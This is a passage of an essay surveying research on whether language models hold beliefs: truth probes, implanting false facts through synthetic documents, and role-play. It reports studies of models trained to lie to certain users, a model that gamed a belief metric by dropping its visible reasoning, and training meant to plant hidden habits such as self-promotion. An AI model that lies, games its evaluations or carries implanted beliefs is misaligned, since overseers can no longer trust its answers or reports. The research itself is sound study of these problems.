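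The second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, including rival cases labelled with the truth, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from separating the two answers. Probes trained on allies also did not always reverse the truth on rival cases. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret number was, these probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival cases. In another test, two probes that were both perfect on allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival cases.

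A psychologist who scanned only honest people's brains would have the same problem. She could not tell whether a signal she found reflected what they believed or what they were about to say.

Jayabahu does not claim that the better probe found a belief. The model's instructions stated the secret number, so the probe may have read a copy of it. In a harder version, a model had to work out the number by comparing two quantities. The probe performed at chance up to layer 16 and perfectly only in deeper layers, which makes simple copying less likely. However, no model lied reliably in this version.

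### One direction or several

The uniformity condition would be easy to meet if a single direction separated true statements from false ones. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues found that they needed two directions, one that separated them in general and another that did so in reverse when a sentence contained "not".

Poulis and colleagues tracked these directions across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on simple positive statements ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, but in the middle layers it ranked them correctly. They concluded that Bürger and colleagues had looked at a layer where the model had only partly computed whether a statement was true.

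The direction also varied with the task. Probes trained on simple facts did poorly on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82, so their truth was still readable to some extent. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the original.

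Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but was little better than chance at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the data did well on everything, so there was a general direction that the narrower training had missed. After removing the most general directions, they also found others that worked for only one kind of truth.

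How much a single direction captures may depend on what the model has learned. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a single direction in small models falls further behind a full linear probe as the model fails to produce a larger share of the facts.

If a model encoded its beliefs along several directions, they would be harder to read, but this would not show that it has none. People may store some beliefs like sentences and others like maps. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a method could still meet their condition if researchers knew where to look for each kind of belief.

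The statements about fiction raise a more serious problem. Ying and colleagues counted "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, and probes trained on ordinary facts classed such statements with the facts. But readers of Tolkien believe only that Frodo carried the ring in the story, not that he really did. A signal that groups fiction with fact in this way seems to mark what it would be correct to say on a subject. It would not separate the real Lafayette from the fictional Falstaff, which is the difference Mill wanted to explain.

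Perhaps the model treats the sentence about Frodo as short for "In the story, Frodo carried the One Ring", much as Langland-Hassan thinks people do when they imagine the events of a novel. Researchers could test this by checking whether the signal differs when the sentence appears in a plot summary rather than in a list of historical events.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Researchers test whether a model uses a signal by changing its activations and checking whether its answers change. Jayabahu did this with the model that always lied to rivals. If the model computed its lies from the signal that the better probe had found, pushing that signal from 1 towards 0 should have changed its answer from 0 to 1. At most 2 answers in 1,000 changed in this way. The model must use the secret number somehow, because it always gives rivals the opposite, but it does not seem to rely on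 that signal.

Ying and colleagues gave a smaller Llama model 1,024 factual questions and compared the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Pushing the activations along most of the specialised directions slightly favoured the right answer, but pushing them along the general direction slightly favoured the wrong one. The general direction may therefore, like the man's pupils, be informative to an observer but play no part in producing the answers. However, this direction also reflected cases where the model had given in to a user, which may be why it worked poorly on plain factual questions. Pushing the activations changed the model's confidence more than its answers.

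Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, found much larger effects. They told a model, for example, that the BBC had named New York as France's capital, then asked it what the capital was. As the model reasoned, they measured how easily they could decode "Paris" and "New York" from its activations. By strengthening one of the two, they steered the final answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

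This is good evidence that the model uses these representations, but weaker evidence that they are beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as the representation of a concept that emerges in response to a prompt. By that definition, someone who wonders whether New York could be a capital already has a belief, though Mill would say she only has an idea. Their measure shows which idea is dominant, and a dominant idea can affect what people say even when they don't believe it. Someone who keeps thinking of "New York" may blurt it out in a quiz and immediately correct herself.

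### Sixteen questions and one hidden number

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) study only what models do, not their activations. In the spirit of interpretationism, they ask whether treating a model as a believer helps predict its answers.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social-science experiment and predicted which of two groups would have the higher average result.

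Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions about each case. Three were about a probability, such as the chance that the patient had the disease. The other 13 required a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Some of these included a rule, such as screening anyone with at least a 20% chance of having the disease. Others included a bet, or a statement of how much worse it was to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

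Many of these questions should have the same answer. Suppose a bet wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 4*p* is more than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is more than 0.2. So a model that accepts this bet should also screen the patient under a rule to screen anyone whose probability of disease is above 20%.

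Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, underlies all 16 answers to a case, and that a higher number always makes a "yes" more likely. They estimated the number from the three questions about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. If the estimate from the three likelihood questions is 0.15, for instance, the model should accept the bet that wins 9 points, which is worth taking when the degree of belief is above 0.1, but decline the one that wins 4.

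This worked well for the strongest models. When Smolin and Wilder compared two cases with different answers, the hidden number put them in the right order, usually 80% to 95% of the time, and it accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions remained accurate for kinds of question and domains that they had not used to fit their formulas. Adding a second hidden number did not help. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

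Weaker models were much less predictable. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently, though their answers still tended to rise and fall with the hidden number.

Herrmann and Levinstein had doubted that bets could reveal a model's beliefs, because a model can't be paid. The strong models still made sensible bets, but perhaps only because they follow instructions about points, not because they want points.

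Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the degree of belief belongs to the model as a whole or to a particular conversation. They had two models write several pieces of reasoning about each case and asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities given for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. In this sense, two conversations with the same model can involve different beliefs.

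The test doesn't show what happens inside the model. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. A simple formula could calculate a patient's risk from age, weight and medical history, and compare it with the threshold in each question. It would pass the kidney test perfectly, but few people would say that it believes anything.

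The test also doesn't separate believing from supposing. Someone halfway through a detective novel could answer all 16 kinds of question about whether the butler did it, and a single number might predict her answers very well, even though she doesn't think the butler exists. The test shows that strong models have something like a stable degree of confidence, but a person can have that about a story too.

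### The argument that models have no beliefs about the world

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models do not have beliefs about cities or patients. A sentence like "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they think only a speaker's intentions and beliefs can settle which. If Sita tells a friend which train goes to New York University, she remembers something about the trains. They say a language model only calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. The same kind of program can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it registers which it is processing. They conclude that if models have any beliefs, these are "about the statistical correlations between tokens" (pieces of text).

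Herrmann and Levinstein reply that an earlier version of this argument rests on a confusion between what a system is trained to do and how it does it. Evolution favoured animals that left more offspring, whether or not their beliefs were true, but people still form true beliefs about many things, partly because doing so helped their ancestors survive. Similarly, a model trained to predict text might do so by keeping track of what the text is about. There is some evidence of this in simple cases. For example, researchers have read the positions of the pieces on an Othello board from the activations of a model trained on the game.

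A language model starts with the same numbers for "bat" whichever kind of bat the text is about. Its layers then add information from earlier words, so "bat" can have different activations after "The cricketer swung his" and after "The cave was home to a". Hattiangadi and Schoubye's further claim that a model represents both kinds of bat by the same numbers is therefore true only before the first layer.

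Skeptics could still ask why the activations in the Othello model are about the board rather than merely correlated with it. This is a fair question, and Lewis's definition of belief doesn't answer it either. But if the skeptics are right that a model's activations aren't about anything, a model can't even have the mere thought that Paris is in France. Mill's question would then not arise for models, because he was asking how believing something differs from merely thinking of it.

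Another argument against attributing beliefs to models is that they change their answers too easily. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of their answers, testing eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Some of the older models agreed that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after being told that friends should trust each other. The newer models often resisted for longer, but sometimes still gave in. Sokol and colleagues conclude only that the claims they tested were not *core* beliefs for these models, meaning beliefs that one would hold on to even when unable to answer a challenge to them.

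Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, warn against concluding too much from failures like these. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may do so because it receives the word in chunks, not because it can't count. They think that if having a belief does not require much, we may attribute beliefs to a model based on its behaviour unless we find a good reason not to. A functionalist or a dispositionalist can accept that condition. Someone who agrees with Smithies that beliefs are feelings of conviction, or dispositions to have them, would first have to find out whether the model feels anything.

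## Whether language models believe what they are made to say

A language model may write "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" because someone has asked it to play Charles Darwin, because its instructions state this as a fact, or because its developers trained it on thousands of documents that presuppose it. Mill compared thoughts of two different people, Lafayette and Falstaff, but researchers can keep a claim fixed and vary only how a model comes to make it. They can then study what the model does with the claim and the activations behind it.

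### Implanting false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured "belief depth", meaning how far a fact implanted in a model behaves like one learned in its original training. They used 24 false facts of varying plausibility. Some concern events after the model's training data ends, so nothing in that data contradicts them (one claims that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025). Others contradict news in the training data (that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022) or technical knowledge (that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane). The least plausible contradict basic science (that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square).

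The researchers implanted each fact in three ways, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions that presented the fact as true, and the researchers kept the most effective. For model editing, they changed the weights that link a subject to an attribute, such as cake baking to 350°F. Finally, they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents in which the fact is true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

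Suppose the claim is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. To see whether the model used the claim, the researchers asked, without mentioning it, for code to control a smart oven, safety rules for commercial bakeries, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. To see whether the model would stand by the claim, they told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. They also used linear probes to test whether the model's activations for the claim resembled those for known truths.

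Model editing worked poorly throughout. Models trained on documents used most of the false facts in other tasks and maintained them when challenged, sometimes trying to persuade the model challenging them. Giving a model longer to think made little difference, and it rejected the false fact while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. Models held to the least plausible facts less consistently. One trained to accept the new law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked what was wrong with a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel would probably say that this model half believes the law.

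Models applied prompted claims to other tasks about as well as claims learned from documents, but gave up the prompted ones when challenged. Prompted claims probably spread because they are in the model's context during every task, so it can reason from them as people reason from a supposition. But a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, which hold what it has learned about cakes, so the model can still give the usual advice when someone objects. Training on documents does change the weights, which leaves the model less of its earlier knowledge to use in correcting itself.

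The instruction to answer from common sense may just cancel the earlier instruction, as a director can tell an actor to drop a part, so it is not a pure test of belief. The debates are better evidence, because the prompted models often gave up their positions in response to arguments.

Slocum and colleagues' tests of behaviour presuppose that belief is a functional role. They fit especially well with Van Leeuwen's account, on which believed contents are available for any purpose but imagined ones only within a game. Resistance to challenge is a more doubtful requirement for belief, since someone who changes her mind as soon as a friend objects did believe what she said, though not firmly.

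The probes depend instead on beliefs sharing a recognisable mark inside the model. The two measures conflict on prompted claims. An ordinary truth probe classed most of these claims as true, and the facts they replaced as false, but the models abandoned the claims under pressure. Perhaps the models briefly believed them and were easy to persuade. Or the probe may register what it would be correct to say in the conversation, which would also explain why Ying and colleagues' probes grouped Frodo's journey with ordinary facts.

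Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, then used these and 20 facts the model had already learned to look for a single direction that separated truths from falsehoods across all the topics. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. But among those implanted with documents, it missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

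Even where the probe succeeded, the model may have believed the claim. The invented documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that. The probe also relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the researchers raise the possibility that the model represented some implanted facts somewhat as people represent suppositions.

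### False labels and pretence

Slocum and colleagues came closer to Mill's contrast when they changed how the training material presented the same false facts. In one version, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer notice listed which parts were false. The model could identify such documents as untrustworthy when asked. Yet training on them implanted the more plausible facts almost as well as training without the notices, and the notices only weakened belief in the least plausible ones.

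This resembles the experiments inspired by Spinoza, in which people also mistook false statements for true ones mainly when the statements sounded plausible. The similarity may be superficial, though, because people forget labels, whereas training adjusts a model's weights to predict the words of each document, and the model can predict most of them without connecting the notice to the claim.

In another version, the researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents. Each began with an instruction that listed the false facts, identified them as false and told the model to pretend they were true. The model learned to answer accordingly, but it no longer gave the false answers when the researchers asked their questions without the instruction.

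Two models can both have practised asserting a falsehood, yet only one keeps asserting it when not told to pretend. A functionalist would say that this model believes the falsehood and the other was pretending, like the child at the tea party who does not look for a puddle. More simply, the other model learned to say certain things after a certain instruction. Pretence in a model may amount to no more than that, but the child also reasons about the upturned cup within the game, and a model can pass this test without doing anything similar. Format also matters, since an instruction to pretend at the top of documents weakened the implanted facts but did not prevent them in every case.

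### Playing Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked what happens when a model plays someone whose beliefs were partly wrong. They used ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five types of person, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they collected 120 false claims that the person probably believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the aether transmits light but rejected a claim about an invented event from before 1882.

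All of these statements are false today. If a probe's score rises equally for the statements the figure believed and those the figure did not, the role has only made falsehoods in general look truer. If it rises more for the statements the figure believed, the role has changed how the model represents truth in a way that fits the figure.

Prompting alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the assigned figure every time. It lowered the probe's scores for all kinds of statements, including plain truths, but scores fell about half as much for falsehoods the figure believed (0.91) as for falsehoods the figure would have rejected (1.88). The role therefore affected how the probe scored the figure's false beliefs, but not enough for them to score like truths.

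Part of this trace depends little on which figure is used. When Sturgeon and colleagues replaced the prompt with 32 facts about the figure's life, the gap between the two kinds of falsehood was 0.88. It was still 0.67 with facts from other figures' lives and 0.33 with facts from an encyclopedia.

They also trained models in more lasting ways. In role training, a model learns from 300 answers in character. In deeper character training, it learns to prefer in-character replies to its usual ones, and is then trained on descriptions of itself written as the figure. For comparison, they trained other models on bad medical advice, which is known to cause misbehaviour on unrelated subjects. After this training, 6% of the Llama model's replies to open questions were clearly misaligned, meaning at odds with human values, up from none.

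To test commitment, the researchers inserted a false claim into the conversation as though the model had made it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depend on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B follow, scaled so that 0 is the probe's average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Claim defended | Later answer fits the claim |
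|---|---|---|---|
| Role training | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After prompting alone, models defended the figures' errors even less often than after role training. The rows are only roughly comparable. The first two rows concern errors that the figures believed, and elsewhere in the paper the 0.12 is a rise relative to the matched falsehoods. In the last row, the percentages cover 13 kinds of statement, but the shift covers only the kinds whose scores rose most, which are falsehoods that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible.

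The role-trained models defended 64.9% of the claims that the figures believed and that are true, a higher rate than for the figures' false beliefs. A model playing Darwin faithfully would be about as sure of the aether as of many things he was right about, so the models' knowledge of modern science seems to have affected their performance. This difference is better evidence that the models were only playing a part than the low rate of defence for false beliefs, which might just be good acting. The prompt for Darwin describes him as modest and ready to admit uncertainty, and the models often backed down while staying in character.

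The deeper training is harder to interpret. Those models defended only 13.5% of the falsehoods that their figure would have rejected, and they denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. These results look like a change of worldview, but a model that had only become better at playing the role would produce them too. Comparing the two kinds of falsehood therefore can't separate belief from performance when researchers measure only what models say. The probe is supposed to help separate them, but it moved less than half as far as it did after the bad medical advice, even though the models defended their claims slightly more often.

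The measures also disagree for the models trained on medical advice. These models defended ordinary falsehoods, such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", at high rates too, but the probe's scores for such statements barely changed. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the challenge partly measures a general unwillingness to back down. The two measures agree somewhat better within the role-trained models, which defended about 7% of statements with a fairly low probe score and 27% of those with a fairly high one.

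Sturgeon and colleagues say that they use "belief" only as shorthand, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance. An interpretationist can explain the role-trained models, because we predict their behaviour better if we suppose that they know modern science and are playing Darwin than if we suppose that they believe in the aether. But Dennett's approach does not require a probe, and by using one the researchers also assume, as Slocum and colleagues do, that the model has an internal marker for what it takes to be true.

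### A tag that means "true"

When challenged, models abandon claims they were given in a prompt, and training them on documents takes a separate run for each fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to combine the two methods. They trained a model on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact before each document in a tag labelled "facts". They then put a fact the model had never seen in the tag and questioned the model, hoping it would treat whatever the tag contained as prior knowledge.

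They counted an answer as showing belief if it followed the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in the model's reasoning. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, met this standard 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When challenged, the trained model did much better than the original but worse than models trained on documents about a single fact.

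Sutradhar and Roger say that by "believes" they mean only that the model behaves as if it does, so their measure assumes a dispositional theory of belief. Their rule against naming the source is stricter than most dispositional theories, since a passenger who says "According to the timetable, the train leaves at nine" usually believes it. The rule makes sense here because a model that keeps mentioning the provided facts may just be obeying them, but it will also exclude some cases that would count as belief in a person. It makes a large difference for Qwen3.6-27B, a bigger model, which followed the facts about 90% of the time but did so without naming their source in at most 20% of cases.

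Since a model might only have learned to pretend, the researchers also used a "Jacobian lens", which translates activations in the middle of the model into the words they point towards. At the end of the tag, they counted how many of the top ten words were ones like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The original model averaged 0.534 such words for a false fact and 0.007 for a true one. After training, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so the lens no longer detected any sign that the model distinguished them.

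The tag is a real example of a label meant to mark its contents as true, but it had little effect on the original model. When Sutradhar and Roger gave that model plainly false statements, the count was 1.46 inside the tag and 1.74 without it. The trained models averaged at most 0.01 inside the tag. Like Leslie's quotation marks, the label works only because of how the trained models treat its contents.

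However, the trained models also showed less sign of falsity without the tag, with counts of 0.31 to 0.34. Training may therefore have weakened their general tendency to register falsehoods, rather than only making them accept the facts in the tag. Using the lens to detect disbelief assumes that a model that disbelieves a claim will be close to producing words like "wrong", but a model could learn to suppress those words without coming to believe the claim.

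The lens also did not show which false facts a model would keep asserting when challenged. The trained model still asserted a false fact after two objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. But it kept asserting facts with many falsity words about as often as facts with few.

Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model further, rewarding it when it acted as if the fact were true and never mentioned the tag. This raised the measured belief rate, and the model now stood firm in 55% of conversations. It was also now more likely to give up facts with a stronger sign of falsity than those with a weaker one.

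They warn that this training makes their main measure harder to trust. They had treated the absence of any mention of the tag as a sign of belief, and then rewarded the model for not mentioning it, so the model may have learned to leave the tag out without believing the facts any more than before. In one early run, the model stopped writing out nearly all of its reasoning, which left it few chances to mention the tag, and it scored a perfect belief rate.

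### Olivine and orrenite

A model that accepts a false fact because it now accepts almost anything would be a poor example of a believer. Sutradhar and Roger therefore asked their models whether various things were real or fictional, and measured the probability of each answer. They matched real things with invented ones that the model could not have read about, such as the mineral olivine with "orrenite" and the Irrawaddy River with the "Ondari River". They also used famous fictions like Hogwarts. The averages for real and invented things were:

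| Model | Real things judged real | Invented things judged real |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6% | 0.8% |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | 96.3% | 34.3% |
| Trained to accept facts in the tag | 95.8% | 11.6% |

Models trained on documents about a single false fact assigned an invented thing a probability of about one in three of being real, even though the documents had nothing to do with these minerals and rivers. For famous fictions, the probability was only about 6%. By the usual tests of belief depth, training on documents about one fact produced the firmer belief, but it also did more damage to the model's ability to tell what exists.

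*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen3-14B on invented documents meant to give it hidden habits, such as promoting itself. Afterwards the model gave the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%, and Harry Potter 55%, up from 1%. The paper calls this damage "reality drift". A model in that state might say that it believes in the real Lafayette, but it would say much the same about the fictional Falstaff.

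A belief can be implanted without drift. Nutter and colleagues trained an earlier version of the model, which had not yet learned to hold conversations, and added the resulting change in weights to the finished version. The new model was at least as sure that what the documents described was real, and much better at recognising when unrelated things were made up. Nutter and colleagues also found that putting a short marker before each document removes most of the drift. Slocum and colleagues had done this, so their models may have drifted less.

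Asking a model whether something is real tests its disposition to assent. This test also fits Brentano's view that to believe in a thing is simply to accept it. Judging by their answers, the models had become more willing to believe in invented things. In probes of their activations, however, the average score for invented things rose only from 45% to 50%, while the score for real things fell from 76% to 60%, which suggests that the models had mostly become less sure of real things. Both measures show that the models distinguished less sharply between real and invented things, but they cannot both be right about how the models had changed.

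### Truth or familiarity

Every probe in these studies might be responding to how familiar a statement is to the model, rather than to whether the model believes it. True statements appear in writing more often than most false ones, and a model trained on 40,000 documents about hot ovens has become familiar with the claim and may also have come to believe it. The experiment on imagining a broken window suggests that people are open to a similar confusion.

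*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared familiar fictions with unfamiliar inventions in 21 models. A typical fiction was that the city of Bikini Bottom, from a children's cartoon, is in the Pacific Ocean, and a typical invention was that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates. Neither is true of the real world, but a model's training data probably includes a great deal about the first and nothing about the second. Judging by the probabilities the models assigned to the key words, true statements were the most familiar on average, followed by false ones, fictions and inventions. A probe trained only on true and false statements could therefore learn to detect familiarity instead of truth.

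They asked each model about true statements, such as that Surat is in India, before and after showing it 100 fictions or 100 inventions. For statements about cities, the typical model stopped calling 17% to 27% of the truths true after the fictions, and 51% to 53% after the inventions. The statements that models stopped calling true often involved rare words, technical terms or ambiguous names such as Lima, which is a city in Ohio as well as the capital of Peru.

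The probes gave a very different result. When Dies and colleagues retrained a probe with the fictions or inventions labelled as true, fewer than 2% of the truths about cities stopped being classed as true, and fewer than 8% in the worst subject. This shows that the truths remained easy to tell apart, but not that the model still accepted them in the conversations where it said otherwise. In those conversations the model read 100 strange sentences before it answered, whereas retraining the probe gave it nothing new to read and only changed how the researchers sorted its activations. To test whether the model still accepted the truths, the researchers would have to apply the original probe while it reads the strange sentences.

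Dies and colleagues count a model as believing a statement when it calls the statement true, and then ask how stable that judgement is. This assumes that the answer expresses what the model takes to be true. A model that has just read a hundred sentences about places like Norminsk may instead have guessed that it is in some sort of game and answered accordingly.

Their results show that familiarity affects how steady a model's answers are, but don't settle what truth probes detect. Other results suggest that familiarity is not the whole explanation. Before any role-play, Sturgeon and colleagues' probe gave nearly the same scores to errors that historical figures believed and to falsehoods they would have rejected, though training data must contain far more about the aether than about newly invented events. Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe separated most implanted falsehoods from implanted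 truths, even though the model had learned both in the same way. The model that had practised pretending was familiar with its false facts, but did not assert them afterwards.

Familiarity remains a serious alternative to belief as an explanation of the results for the most plausible implanted facts, which even the stricter probe could not tell from truths. A fairer test would compare familiar claims that a model rejects, such as that Bikini Bottom is a real city, with obscure truths that it accepts. If a probe still classified the obscure truths as true and the familiar claims as false, it could hardly be measuring familiarity alone.
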